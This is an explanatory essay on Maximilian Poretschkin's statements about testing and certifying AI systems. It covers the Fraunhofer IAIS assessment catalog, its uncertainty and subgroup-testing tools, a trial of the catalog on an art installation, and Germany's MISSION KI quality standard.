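# Maximilian Poretschkin's public statements on testing and certifying AI

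## Who Poretschkin is and why he says AI needs its own tests

Maximilian Poretschkin is a physicist who heads the department "AI Assurance and Assessments" at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), a German research institute. He works on AI assessment, the structured examination of an AI system, or the processes around it, against stated criteria. He holds that specialists can define trustworthiness as a set of requirements and check whether an AI system meets them, and that a check by an independent body gives people a reason to trust the result. Companies have had a more pressing reason to listen since August 2024, when the EU's AI Act came into force, because it imposes duties that depend on the risk of how AI is used.

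### Career and public statements

Poretschkin studied physics and mathematics in Bonn and Amsterdam, took a doctorate in mathematical physics and went to the University of Pennsylvania as a postdoctoral researcher. Researchr's conference profile, *Maximilian Poretschkin*, also lists a 2015 dissertation prize from the University of Bonn. He then worked for the strategy consultancy Bain & Company. The Lamarr Institute's profile, *Maximilian Poretschkin*, dates his research at Fraunhofer IAIS from 2018. He led the AI assurance and certification team there until Fraunhofer IAIS made the subject its sixth department and put him in charge, as it announced in *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025).

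The Lamarr profile still gives Poretschkin's older title of team leader, but Fraunhofer IAIS's own service page, *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*, lists him as head of department. A colleague seems to have taken over his role as leader of ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("Certified AI"), a project with funding from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia that develops assessment criteria and test tools. The institute still introduced Poretschkin as the project's consortium leader in June 2024, but AIDAQ's *Fabian Malms*, a speaker page for an event in September 2026, names Malms, a project manager in Poretschkin's department, as the project's leader.

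Outside the institute, Poretschkin led the working group on testing and certification for the German AI standardisation roadmap, in which the standards bodies DIN and DKE set out which technical standards for AI are still missing. He has therefore helped to shape the standards for testing AI while his department sells such tests. Fraunhofer IAIS offers companies assessments with a written report, test laboratories and training on the AI Act. This arrangement is common in applied research and gives him expertise that few others have, but it also means that he and his employer stand to gain if people accept that AI needs assessing.

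Poretschkin has shown test tools at the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair, and written an explanatory blog post for the Lamarr Institute, a German centre for machine-learning research. He also wrote a guest article on the AI Act for a magazine of the German actuaries' association (Poretschkin, 2025). He is the first of the AI Assessment Catalog's fourteen authors; its English edition is titled *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023). He was also one of four editors of *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments* (Görge, Haedecke and colleagues), the proceedings of a 2024 meeting in Cologne.

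Most of the short quotations, though, came through a press office. Fraunhofer's press staff quoted him in at least six releases between May 2022 and February 2025. Three texts quoted him for the Hannover Messe in successive years, namely Fraunhofer IAIS (2022), Fraunhofer IAIS's *Trust is good, but AI control is better* (2023) and a 2024 text distributed by the science news service idw. In April 2023 idw also carried his remarks on high-risk uses. Fraunhofer IAIS (2023) quoted him on the planned German quality label, Fraunhofer IAIS (2024) on a symposium, and the February 2025 release on his new department. The trade site Metrology News repeated his words from the 2024 fair release. Interviews with independent newspapers, broadcasters or podcasts are much harder to find than the releases.

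Press releases can mix Poretschkin's words with those of his institute, Fraunhofer IAIS. The institute listed him beside two press officers as an editor of *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung* (2019), an early announcement of the catalog. Other releases separate the two more clearly. In the February 2025 release, the institute calls the catalog a kind of gold standard in Germany. Poretschkin himself says, more modestly, that his team has examined "a large number" of AI applications since the catalog appeared, but this is also hard to check because he gives no figure.

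### Why ordinary software tests fall short

Poretschkin wrote the Lamarr post *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* while the AI Act was still a draft. In it, he explains why AI needs its own tests. He begins with tasks AI already performs, such as driver assistance, medical image analysis and credit checks. He argues that people will accept AI in these areas only if they can trust that it works correctly and that its makers kept to high standards. But the established procedures for testing software do not carry over to AI.

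A tester of conventional software checks the program part by part. A payroll program, for example, has one routine for income tax and another for overtime. The tester checks that each routine returns what it should, then combines the results to judge the whole program. A neural network mostly lacks such parts. Its behaviour comes from a great many numerical parameters fitted to data during training, and nobody can specify what any single parameter should do, so the tester has to examine the network as a whole.

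Poretschkin uses the term "open-world context" for a situation where the possible inputs are practically unlimited, so a tester can hardly determine how many of them the tests have covered. Even a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take about 10^1888 different forms. A car's camera produces much larger pictures, of scenes that no one has photographed before.

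Ordinary programs also accept more inputs than anyone could try, so the difference is partly one of degree. But an engineer can read ordinary code, see that a thousand cases run through the same branch, and test one or two of them. An engineer can rarely do the same by reading a neural network's parameters.

The post mentions that mathematical proofs can partly solve this problem. For some network architectures and activation functions (the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its output), one can prove that the outputs stay within certain bounds for every input in a precisely described set, including inputs that no one has tried. Poretschkin thought the method was not yet practical for many applications, and he therefore argued for research into systematic testing.

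Poretschkin's other reason is that an AI system's test result may lose its validity over time. The system may go on learning in use, or it may stay the same while its surroundings change, so that the data it receives no longer resemble the data it learned from. He concludes that AI needs procedures for continuous testing.

A change in surroundings is the more common of these two problems. Baeva, Brunner and colleagues (2023) note in *Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher\*innen?*, a white paper on which certification helps consumers, that most systems do not learn continuously; their makers update them in planned steps. Poretschkin is one of the paper's twelve authors and led the workshops behind it with Gergana Baeva of the Centre for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ZVKI), whose work centres on consumers. To illustrate a change in surroundings, the paper gives the example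 of an older collision-avoidance system that may fail to recognise new car models as vehicles. Its test result is then out of date even though the system itself has not changed.

This part of the argument is persuasive, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to put a seal on an AI product, because the seal stays on the product after the test is over. Baeva and colleagues therefore ask for monitoring inside the company, regular audits of that monitoring, and clear criteria for when a system needs a new certificate. They add that the technical questions remain unsolved for systems that keep learning.

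### What to test, and for which use

Testing AI requires criteria, and Poretschkin bases his on the concept of trustworthy AI, which he divides into dimensions. An early version appears in *Vertrauenswürdiger Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a white paper by Cremers, Englander and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers. Poretschkin was one of its three project leads. It lists six dimensions: fairness, transparency, autonomy and control, data protection, security, and reliability. Security covers the usual questions of safe operation, while reliability covers the particular difficulties of testing complex models such as deep neural networks. The group defined the dimensions so that, as far as possible, a different kind of expert could examine each one. The EU's expert group on AI had published ethics guidelines in April 2019, but Cremers and colleagues found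 them too general to use for certification.

The importance of each dimension depends on the application. In the Lamarr post, Poretschkin compares two examples. A predictive maintenance system estimates when a machine will need repair and is unlikely to discriminate unjustly against anyone, so an assessor can give fairness little weight. A system that helps a bank judge creditworthiness may treat whole groups of applicants worse than others, so the assessor should examine fairness thoroughly. It therefore makes sense to call an AI system trustworthy only for a specific use.

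His two examples are easy cases at opposite ends of the scale, but the consumer white paper describes harder ones. A smartwatch is harmless until someone uses its readings for a medical diagnosis, and then it needs a much stricter examination than its maker may have planned for. In software that sorts job applications, data protection can conflict with fairness. To find out whether the software disadvantages a group, an assessor would like to know who belongs to it, but the employer often should not collect that information. Someone must then decide which requirement takes priority, because measurement alone cannot determine that. Large language models are also difficult to fit into the scheme because they have no particular field of use. Baeva and colleagues conclude that an assessor cannot meaningfully certify such a component without looking at the context in which a company uses it.

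### Assessing the process and assessing the product

Poretschkin looks for methods in neighbouring fields such as IT security, where he finds two approaches. A process assessment examines how an organisation develops and runs its AI, such as how it spots risks or looks after its data. A product assessment examines one particular application. The assessor either validates what the application does or works through a structured risk analysis to show that the maker has dealt adequately with the important risks. A product assessment in his sense can therefore consist largely of reasoned documents, with measurements as only one part.

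Poretschkin openly states that process assessment assumes good processes lead to good AI applications. He offers no evidence for this in the post, and his own account of neural networks gives a reason for caution. A careful team with excellent records can still release a network that fails on inputs nobody thought to try. Product tests have weaknesses too, since they cover only a sample of possible inputs and provide little information about what the company will do when the application's surroundings change.

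Product tests and process assessments complement each other. The consumer white paper calls product tests indispensable for critical uses. It recommends process assessment for matters that instruments can barely measure, such as the protection of fundamental rights, and for companies with so many low-risk systems that testing each one would cost more than the market would bear. It also describes a third kind of certification, which covers the organisation as a whole and its general ability to build trustworthy AI.

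### Does independent assessment create trust?

Poretschkin also claims that the public will trust AI that passes such tests. Near the start of the Lamarr post, he writes that independent evaluations "have proven to be a reliable way to build trust", but he cites no study and names no product for which this happened. Cremers and colleagues were more careful in the earlier white paper, writing that certification based on a competent and neutral assessment *can* create trust and acceptance. Jörn Müller-Quade, a professor of cryptography in Karlsruhe, used the same verb in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *3 Questions for Jörn Müller-Quade*, where he said that certificates "can provide orientation" and explained why not every AI system needs testing.

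The claim fits common sense. Few parents can test baby food and few passengers can inspect a lift, so they rely on someone else having done it. The consumer white paper opens with these examples and cites surveys in which people say they strongly want outside checks on AI. One of those surveys was commissioned by the association of the TÜV companies, which make money from inspections. A wish for checks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who want a label may still not notice it or believe it.

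Experience with other voluntary labels is discouraging. Baeva and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Maike Gossen and others of products that large German online shops marked as sustainable. Only 14 percent carried a credible label checked by a third party, while two thirds carried one that the manufacturer or retailer had defined and awarded itself. Shoppers cannot keep track of so many labels, which usually leaves them confused and sceptical, according to the white paper. Most of these labels lacked the independent evaluation that Poretschkin speaks of, so the findings do not refute him, but they do suggest that a sound label can lose its value among many unsound ones.

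Poretschkin and his co-authors therefore say that a voluntary certificate needs minimum standards and an independent, preferably accredited, assessor. They say consumers must know that the certificate exists and be able to understand it, and anyone who wants to compare labels must be able to look up the criteria. They wrote in 2023 that research was still insufficient on the central question of how certificates could help consumers act with more confidence. That statement is considerably more cautious than the one in Poretschkin's blog post.

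They also ask whether consumers can refuse the AI without suffering for it, a question that applies to his own example of the credit check. A loan applicant does not choose the bank's scoring model and usually cannot opt out of it. A thorough fairness assessment might protect that applicant very well by forcing the bank to repair the model before using it. That protection does not depend on whether the applicant ever sees the certificate or trusts the bank more because of it.

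## Hannover Messe: showing that trustworthiness can be measured

Poretschkin presented his argument at the Hannover Messe in three successive years. The fair attracts people who make, buy and run machines, so he had to show them what an AI assessment looks like in practice. His team brought software that helps testers find weaknesses in neural networks, with criteria drawn from the AI Assessment Catalog, the institute's guideline for building and assessing trustworthy AI. The tools measure some properties of an AI system, but an assessor still has to decide which measurements matter and whether the results are good enough.

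### What he showed in 2022, 2023 and 2024

At the 2022 fair, held from 30 May to 2 June, Fraunhofer IAIS shared the state of North Rhine-Westphalia's stand with the standards body DIN. It showed the "uncertAInty explorer", a demonstrator that revealed gaps in an AI's analysis of, for example, a traffic situation. Poretschkin was due to speak on 31 May about ways to prove that AI systems are trustworthy. In the announcement, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Blick in die Blackbox* (2022), he said that an AI assessment can ensure that a system works correctly and safely, and can promote trust in it. He cited a 2021 study by his own institute as support. But in the catalog, Poretschkin and colleagues describe that study as a discussion of what organisations need in governance and management, including the standards then in preparation. Such a discussion is poor evidence that assessed systems make fewer mistakes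 or that people trust them more.

The 2023 fair ran from 17 to 21 April, a few months after ChatGPT launched, and the press office's announcement opened with the chatbot. At the stand, visitors could follow a systematic quality test of an AI application on an interactive medical demonstrator. According to Fraunhofer's *Mit Prüftools KI-Systeme vertrauenswürdig und transparent gestalten* (2023), the team presented ScrutinAI, uncertAInty and a benchmarking tool. Poretschkin said that AI in fields such as medical diagnosis, personnel management and finance must deliver "absolutely reliable results". No test on a sample of inputs can establish that, but his tools are useful because they measure how far a system falls short of it.

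Two days later his institute, Fraunhofer IAIS, published a second announcement, *Vertrauen ist gut, KI-Kontrolle besser* (2023), with slightly different versions of the same quotations. In the 3 April version he said that the draft AI Act put his examples in the high-risk category; in the 5 April version he said this of "many" of them. Benchmarking "helps" companies choose a model in one version and "can" help them in the other. Both versions repeat his 2022 explanation of uncertainty almost word for word. Someone evidently edited these quotations, so it would be unwise to read much into a single verb.

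At the 2024 fair, held from 22 to 26 April, the subject of the main exhibit changed from medicine to manufacturing. Poretschkin said in Fraunhofer IAIS's *Lösungen für leistungsfähige und vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) that many companies had built AI prototypes and now wanted to use them in series production. He argued that they needed systematic tests to find weaknesses that had not shown up in the prototype. This argument for testing is more practical than the one about public trust.

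The article "Trust with Method" could be mistaken for one of Poretschkin's statements, but it is not his and neither quotes nor names him. It appeared in December 2024 in *Creating the Future Together*, a magazine from IPAI, an AI innovation centre in Heilbronn, and presents recommendations by "Fraunhofer researchers". These researchers work at a different institute from his, Fraunhofer IAO, and IPAI commissioned their white paper.

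### uncertAInty: when to hand over to a human

A network that classifies objects on the road might assign 70 percent to "pedestrian", 20 percent to "cyclist" and 10 percent to "signpost". These figures are often misleading as measures of confidence. Poretschkin and colleagues warn in the catalog that neural networks commonly give high values even when they are blatantly wrong. The uncertAInty method adds an estimate of how reliable the network's output is in each situation. The estimate should show high uncertainty when, for example, the input is unlike anything in the training data.

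The developer can then set a threshold. The car acts on the network's output only if the confidence is high enough. Otherwise, it switches to a fallback, such as slowing down, or a human makes the final decision. The catalog lists several established ways to obtain the estimate. In one, the deep ensemble, the developer trains several networks for the same task and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. In its announcements for the fair, Fraunhofer does not specify which technique uncertAInty uses or give any error rates.

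Testers can check the confidence figures too. Among all the cases in which the network reports 90 percent confidence, it should be right about 90 percent of the time. One measure for this is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the test cases into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

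Here n_b is the number of cases in group b, and N is the total number of test cases. A value of zero means that confidence and accuracy match in every group.

The catalog includes the example of a person-detection system whose estimates are good enough overall but overconfident when people wear bright clothes. A cautious threshold also has a drawback. On a production line, where Poretschkin suggested using the method to reduce scrap, poor estimates cause too many sound products to be inspected manually or thrown away. The catalog also calls for developers to test the handover by deliberately triggering the fallback under real conditions.

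### ScrutinAI and benchmarking: looking behind the average

ScrutinAI helps testers search for groups of inputs on which a network performs badly. In Fraunhofer's example, an AI application detects anomalies and diseases on CT scans, and a tester wants to know whether it detects all kinds of anomaly equally well.

In an invented example, a hospital tests such an application on 1,000 abnormal scans. Of these, 900 show a common type of anomaly, and the application detects 95 percent of them, or 855. The other 100 show a rare type, and it detects 60 of them. Its overall detection rate is 91.5 percent, but it misses the anomaly in 40 of the 100 patients with the rare type. Those 40 account for almost half of its 85 misses, although only a tenth of the scans show the rare type.

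Once testers find the weakness, the developer can add training scans of the rare type, or the hospital can decide not to use the application for that purpose. Poretschkin said the same search works for an application that detects material faults in safety-critical components, because the aim is always to find the network's shortcomings.

To form the groups, the tester needs a record of which type of anomaly each scan shows. Rates measured on small groups are also less precise. With 100 scans, a measured rate of 60 percent is compatible with a true rate of roughly 50 to 70 percent; with 10 scans, the range is about 30 to 85 percent. A tester who looks through hundreds of small groups will find some that look bad by chance, and should check those again on new scans. The example also doesn't show how often the application raises a false alarm, because it contains no healthy patients.

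The benchmarking tool compares several models on the same task. Suppose a second model detects 90 percent of the common anomalies and 85 percent of the rare ones. Its overall rate of 89.5 percent is lower than the first model's, yet many doctors would prefer it. The tool can show both sets of figures, but the hospital has to decide what it values. Users must also decide what counts as fair before using the tool's function for measuring the fairness of training data, which Fraunhofer recommended for software that helps to select job applicants.

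### Describing the possible inputs

In 2024 Poretschkin explained the method behind these searches. Because nobody can try every possible picture, his team first specifies exactly where the AI system is to work and then describes the possible inputs using parameters that are meaningful to people.

For a camera that inspects metal parts, for example, the team might list five levels of lighting, four camera angles and six types of defect, which makes 120 combinations. Testers can collect pictures for each combination and see where the error rate rises. They can also see which combinations are missing from the test data. The catalog similarly suggests laying a grid over the space of possible inputs and looking for empty cells.

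This makes the task manageable, but only by leaving things out. If nobody listed oil as a parameter, the testers may never notice that the network fails when a thin film of oil covers the part. They cannot list everything either, because ten parameters with five values each already give almost ten million combinations. The method therefore suits a factory, where engineers control the lighting and know the parts, much better than a public road. In the catalog, Poretschkin and colleagues concede that a review of coverage "can never be conclusive" for open-world applications. They ask for a strategy to deal with new situations during operation, for example by logging them.

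### From the risk to a verdict

Assessors can use the tools to answer particular questions about a system. The AI Assessment Catalog is meant to help them get from such answers to a judgement about the whole application. It starts with a protection requirements analysis, in which the assessor rates the damage a failure could do in each of the six dimensions as low, medium or high. The assessor can skip a dimension rated low, but reliability must always be rated at least medium, because an application whose errors do not matter could just as well produce random outputs.

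For the remaining dimensions, the assessor or developer analyses the risks in detail, sets objectives and defines criteria that show whether the application meets them. The developer then documents the measures taken against each risk, which can concern the data, the AI component, the software and equipment around it, or its later operation. Finally, the assessor evaluates the individual risks, then each dimension, and then the application as a whole.

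In the CT example, the need for reliability would be rated high, since a wrong output can lead to physical harm. The application might miss the rare anomaly, so one criterion might be a detection rate of at least 90 percent for every type. The developer could add scans to the training data, build in an uncertainty estimate, let a radiologist check doubtful cases and repeat the test every few months. If the rate for the rare type stayed at 60 percent, the assessor would record a gap and judge whether the other measures made the remaining risk acceptable.

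| Step | What yields numbers | What rests on documents and judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Protection requirements | Usually nothing | How serious a failure would be |
| Criteria | Detection rate, calibration error, coverage of the inputs | Which measure suits the use, and what value is good enough |
| Measures | Test results | Records of data sources, design choices and planned processes |
| Overall judgement | Nothing new | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

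The catalog sets no general minimum values, because a threshold that suits one application would be too strict or too lax for another. Its example is the BLEU score, which compares a machine translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The German standardisation roadmap recommends at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. Most AI applications have no such recommendation, so the developer proposes and justifies a target. Two competent assessors could therefore both measure 60 percent and reach different verdicts.

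The final assessment follows firm rules, however, and high accuracy cannot simply make up for discrimination. If an unacceptable risk remains in any relevant dimension, the assessor must not call the application trustworthy. If the remaining risks are negligible in every dimension, the assessor should call it trustworthy. In the cases in between, the developer must plausibly show that the risks are hard to avoid because dimensions conflict, for example when a more transparent system would be easier to attack.

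Much of the evidence consists of documents. The catalog marks each requirement as documentation, a test, a process or a combination of these, and even the choice of a target value for accuracy counts as documentation. An assessor may rely on the developer's test results or run independent tests, which, according to the catalog, give greater assurance. The amount of measurement behind a verdict can therefore vary widely. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) calls the catalog the most comprehensive guideline of its kind but finds it cumbersome in practice. For example, developers have to look through all six dimensions to check whether they have done everything necessary for their data.

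### A trial on an art installation

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, researchers from the Know Center and Graz University of Technology in Austria, tried the catalog on RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer. A visitor watches a film about a riot while a webcam records the visitor's face. A small neural network classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues. The network came from EmoPy, an open-source project that its developers had long since stopped working on.

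The researchers collected everything available about the installation, including articles, code and a TED talk, and treated it as the system's documentation. They had to assume which version of the network the installation used and which emotions it recognised. They then described the system and its life cycle, and rated two of the six dimensions, transparency and security, as low and the other four as medium. They examined only two of those four, reliability and fairness.

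The application did not pass. The researchers judged that it performed "well enough" on reliability but lacked complete documentation and tests of its robustness. On fairness, they found no defined target groups, no metrics and too little analysis of bias. The lead developer answered questions, but there was no team to repair the system or fill the gaps, so the researchers could only accept or reject it as it stood. That difficulty came from their choice of system and would arise with any method.

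The researchers also had difficulties with the catalog itself. They found it thorough but slow to use, with some questions that nearly repeated others and little guidance on how to answer them. It also never directly instructs the assessor to examine code, they noted. *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, a poster on the trial by Autischer, Kowald and Waxnegger, describes the process as potentially "time-intensive and rigid" but its step-by-step structure as generally effective.

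They then rebuilt the network to improve it and reported the result in a follow-up, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026). Their reconstruction of the old model was right in about 54 percent of cases, but its average confidence was only 27 percent. An even spread across the four emotions would give 25 percent, so the network's reported confidence hardly distinguished between them. The accuracy figures in the documentation had not revealed this, which is a good reason to run Poretschkin's uncertainty tests and to be wary of assessments that rely on documents.

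The improved model reached 68 percent accuracy, above the researchers' 60 percent minimum, and they concluded that it met the catalog's criteria for reliability and fairness. They also counted the rise in its average confidence to 78.7 percent as an improvement. But if that average covers all the test images, the model is now overconfident, because its confidence exceeds its accuracy by about ten percentage points, and its expected calibration error must be at least that large.

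The fairness result depends even more on judgement. Accuracy was only 46 percent for people aged 70 and over, against more than 68 percent for the younger groups. The researchers accepted this because they could find no further training data and older people were not the installation's main audience. They added that the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for a different use. That may be reasonable for an art installation, but it means that the people who built the system could pass it on fairness despite a gap of over 20 percentage points.

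The trial therefore supports a limited version of Poretschkin's claim. The catalog's questions led the researchers to look for data on age, gender and race that the original system lacked, and they built a better model as a result. The trial does not show that independent assessors would agree on a verdict, because the same team chose the thresholds, improved the model and assessed it. The researchers also left out two dimensions that they had rated medium, so they never reached the catalog's final judgement on the whole application.

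### How far the method reaches generative AI

The 2023 announcement cited ChatGPT to explain why AI needs testing, yet the tools on show examined a system that sorts scans into categories. In 2024 Poretschkin and colleagues at his institute published a German white paper on generative AI, "Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models" (translated title). Foundation models are large, general models, such as those behind chatbots, on which companies build products. The white paper explains how the particular risks of generative AI can affect these products and, according to Fraunhofer IAIS, how to assess and safeguard them. The assessment is thus still of an application with a purpose, which fits Poretschkin's view that an AI system is trustworthy only for a specific use.

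This can work for a narrow product. A company that builds an assistant for questions about one machine's manual can list the models of the machine, the kinds of question and the languages, and test each combination. A general chatbot has no comparable list, because its users may ask about anything.

Scoring the answers is harder too. A CT scan either shows the anomaly or does not, whereas a question can have many good answers in different words. The catalog's measures for language include the BLEU score and perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts a text. Neither measures whether an answer is true. Testers can ask experts to grade answers, but the measurement then depends partly on the experts' judgement.

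The catalog is also limited because it generally assumes that an application contains one AI component. Assessors can use it to examine several components separately, but Poretschkin and colleagues state that it does not address how the components interact. A company chatbot may combine a language model with a second model that finds documents and a third that blocks unsuitable answers. Each model could pass its own test, but the combination could fail if, for instance, the search model supplied an outdated document and the language model repeated it fluently. If the company rents the language model from a provider that keeps the training data secret, it may also be unable to document that data as the catalog requires.

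The Austrian trials cannot show how serious these problems are, because the network they tested only classified its input as one of four emotions and did not generate content. Autischer and colleagues suggest that researchers next try to certify a model that a company uses.

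## The German AI quality label and the claim of a competitive advantage

Most companies that use AI have no legal duty to let anyone examine it, so they need another reason to pay for an assessment. In 2023 the German government and six partner organisations, including Poretschkin's institute, set out to give them a reason by introducing a voluntary quality label. The label was meant to make customers trust products more and give their makers an advantage over competitors. Poretschkin offered test criteria for this plan. The promise of a competitive advantage came mainly from others, who gave no sales figures to support it.

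### The announcement of November 2023

Volker Wissing, then federal minister for digital affairs and transport, announced the initiative MISSION KI at a conference in Mainz on 24 November 2023. acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, ran it with 32 million euros of federal money. Besides working on the label, the initiative would link data from different industries, support start-ups and open AI centres in Berlin and Kaiserslautern, according to acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023). The partners for the label were Fraunhofer IAIS, the consultancy PwC Germany, the electrical engineering association VDE, TÜV AI Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and CertifAI.

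The voluntary label was meant to fill a gap in the AI Act, which was still a draft. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) explains that the law regulates high-risk systems in detail but imposes only a transparency duty on some others. Many systems do not have even that duty. For example, a company that sells software for forecasting demand for spare parts can test it thoroughly or hardly at all, and its customers have no common standard for judging how well it was tested.

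### Who promised a competitive advantage

In the announcement, Wissing said that "AI made in Germany" could become an international competitive advantage if the government made it easier for German companies to bring high-quality, secure AI to market. He did not say that a label alone would achieve this. acatech wrote that the label would create trust, make AI applications easier to market and so help German companies compete.

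In the same Fraunhofer IAIS release, Poretschkin instead said that people can work with machines in a trusting way only if developers make AI systems demonstrably transparent and reliable. He offered his institute's knowledge of test procedures and named the AI Assessment Catalog, which he said his team had already tried successfully with companies, as one basis for the work.

Searches of his talks, articles and press quotations found no passage in which he alone promises companies a competitive advantage. The closest passage is in *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer et al., 2026), a white paper he wrote with seven others. It lists sales promotion as the last of seven reasons for companies to care about trustworthy AI, and states that companies that clearly commit to the trustworthiness of their AI "can" stand out from competitors. Poretschkin shares responsibility for that statement,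 but it is about a commitment to trustworthiness in general and does not mention a label.

His institute, Fraunhofer IAIS, goes further on its service page *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*, which names him as the contact. The institute tells companies that proven quality creates competitive advantages and that the MISSION KI standard helps them stand out. His own quotation on the page is only about his team's expertise.

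### Eight theses on when a certificate helps

Poretschkin had already helped to work out what a voluntary certificate would need. The consumer white paper of 2023, by Baeva and colleagues, puts forward eight theses:

1. Voluntary certificates need minimum standards and independent assessors.
2. Assessors should examine both the product and the processes behind it, and critical uses always require a product test.
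3. An assessment should cover the AI component, the whole product and the surroundings in which it operates.
4. Assessors need clearly defined skills, and consumer groups should help to develop the procedures.
5. Uses with different risks need separate certificates, but the effort should stay reasonable.
6. Certificates must allow for changes over time, with clear rules for renewal.
7. Consumers and other affected people must be able to find the certificate and understand it.
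8. Consumers, civil society organisations and researchers must be able to see who was involved in the assessment and which criteria applied.

It is hard to make an assessment independent while keeping the effort reasonable. An outside assessor costs money, but Baeva and colleagues warn that a company assessing itself may set its requirements too low, pick convenient criteria, test too little or neglect monitoring afterwards. They suggest saving effort by covering several similar uses in one procedure. This would suit a supplier that sells nearly the same inspection software to ten factories, but not one whose language model drafts advertisements for one customer and summarises medical records for another.

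They also recommend communicating a simple message to most people and full details to experts, because parents choosing a product for a child want more information than someone browsing an online shop. To limit confusion, they suggest that several accredited certifiers could award one common, legally protected mark.

### From a label to a quality standard

The partners presented a first version of their standard in October 2024 and the finished one in November 2025. By then the emphasis had shifted, and VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) describes a voluntary quality standard, a digital testing portal and a test report, but no label. The standard applies to AI systems below the high-risk threshold and is mainly for start-ups and small and medium-sized companies.

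The label's six dimensions are much like those of the Fraunhofer catalog, though the label treats data quality and data protection together. *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalog of tools for trustworthy AI, lists three main sources for the label's criteria: the Fraunhofer catalog, a VDE specification, and criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's federal IT security office.

A company first describes what its system is for and how it works. It then rates how much protection each requirement needs in that use, much as in the catalog. Next, it breaks each dimension down into criteria, then indicators, then "observables", points that someone can check. Each observable receives a grade from A to D, where D means the system does not meet the requirement.

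For example, a start-up's software might draft replies to customers' emails. The emails contain personal data, so the start-up rates the need to protect them as high, and a high need requires an A. If its measures earn only a B for that criterion, the software fails, even with an A on every other criterion. The start-up can then improve its data protection and repeat the assessment.

The OECD entry describes a passing result as a plausibility check. It means that the documented measures appear appropriate for the identified needs, but the standard does not quantify the remaining risk. The result applies only to the version the company assessed. It lapses if the company changes the purpose or significantly modifies the system, or if outside conditions change materially.

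These rules fit the theses on separate uses and renewal well, but the standard departs from the first thesis by making outside validation optional. A company may rate its own need for protection, grade its own measures and declare that it has passed. Baeva and colleagues write that the results of such self-assessments are not certificates in the proper sense, so a self-assessed pass is less than Poretschkin and his co-authors had asked for.

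### Pilots and early use

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) developed test methods for the initiative and tried them in medicine and health care. DFKI's *TrustifAI* project covered five fields: detecting skin cancer in images, spotting risks before intubation, supporting decisions on tumour treatment, planning ambulance services and training psychotherapists. These trials are demanding, but several concern medical decisions to which the AI Act's high-risk rules may well apply, so they are less useful for judging how a small software company would cope with the standard for an ordinary office product. DFKI's project description does not report how the applications scored.

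There are few signs of the standard's use in 2026. The OECD entry still listed no use cases in January, but the standard was only two months old and companies have to submit use cases themselves. In February, VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offered companies workshops and continuous support for assessments under the standard. The offer shows that VDE expects demand, but it includes no customer numbers. MISSION KI ended in December 2025, a month after presenting the finished standard, so wider use of the standard now depends on the project's partners and the free software.

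### Why a label could pay, and when it would not

Jörn Müller-Quade argued in his interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme that a certificate can give conscientious makers an advantage, because customers cannot judge for themselves whether an AI system is safe in a particular context.

As an invented example, suppose customers would pay €100 for a good AI product and €60 for a poor one but cannot tell them apart. If half the products are good, customers will pay about €80 for any of them. A good product costs €90 to make and a poor one €50, so makers of good products lose €10 per sale and leave the market, while makers of poor ones stay in business. If only good products can obtain a label, customers will pay €100 for a labelled product, and its maker earns €10 per sale.

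But the criteria have to be strict. If poor products can carry the label too, customers learn nothing from it and the price falls back to €80. The maker must also recover the cost of the assessment, which takes 2,000 sales if the assessment costs €20,000. A large supplier may reach that number in weeks, but a start-up may never reach it. If only a quarter of customers know the label, the maker has to reach 8,000 potential buyers to find 2,000 who do.

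Customers must also care about what the label certifies and have no easier way to find out. A factory can test inspection software on its own parts before buying it, and may trust the result more than any label. Fraunhofer IAIS's flyer *AI Trustworthiness Check* argues that such trials are expensive and that users often discover weaknesses only after introducing a system. This is plausible, but Fraunhofer IAIS has a financial interest in the claim because the flyer advertises its paid assessment.

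The claim of a competitive advantage seems strongest for professional buyers. A city that buys a chatbot can require a test report in its tender and have an expert read it, so the standard does not need to be well known. VDE expects the standard to help suppliers in procurement and to give public authorities common criteria for comparing offers. If authorities did require it, suppliers that meet it would have a real advantage, but more because of the tender rules than because of wider trust in the label.

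Even then, the advantage would not necessarily go to German companies. The published procedure assesses a product and its use, and the assessment software is open source, so a French or American supplier could presumably use it too. That would be good for customers but would do less to fulfil Wissing's hope that "AI made in Germany" becomes an advantage for German industry.

### What companies say, and what nobody has measured

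Others connected with MISSION KI have repeated the promise. Simon Boffen, the initiative's deputy project manager, said in *Trusted AI as a Location Advantage* (2025), an interview by the internet industry association eco, that companies using the standard stand out and can become more competitive. He cited no company that had won a contract by using the standard, which was still in trials.

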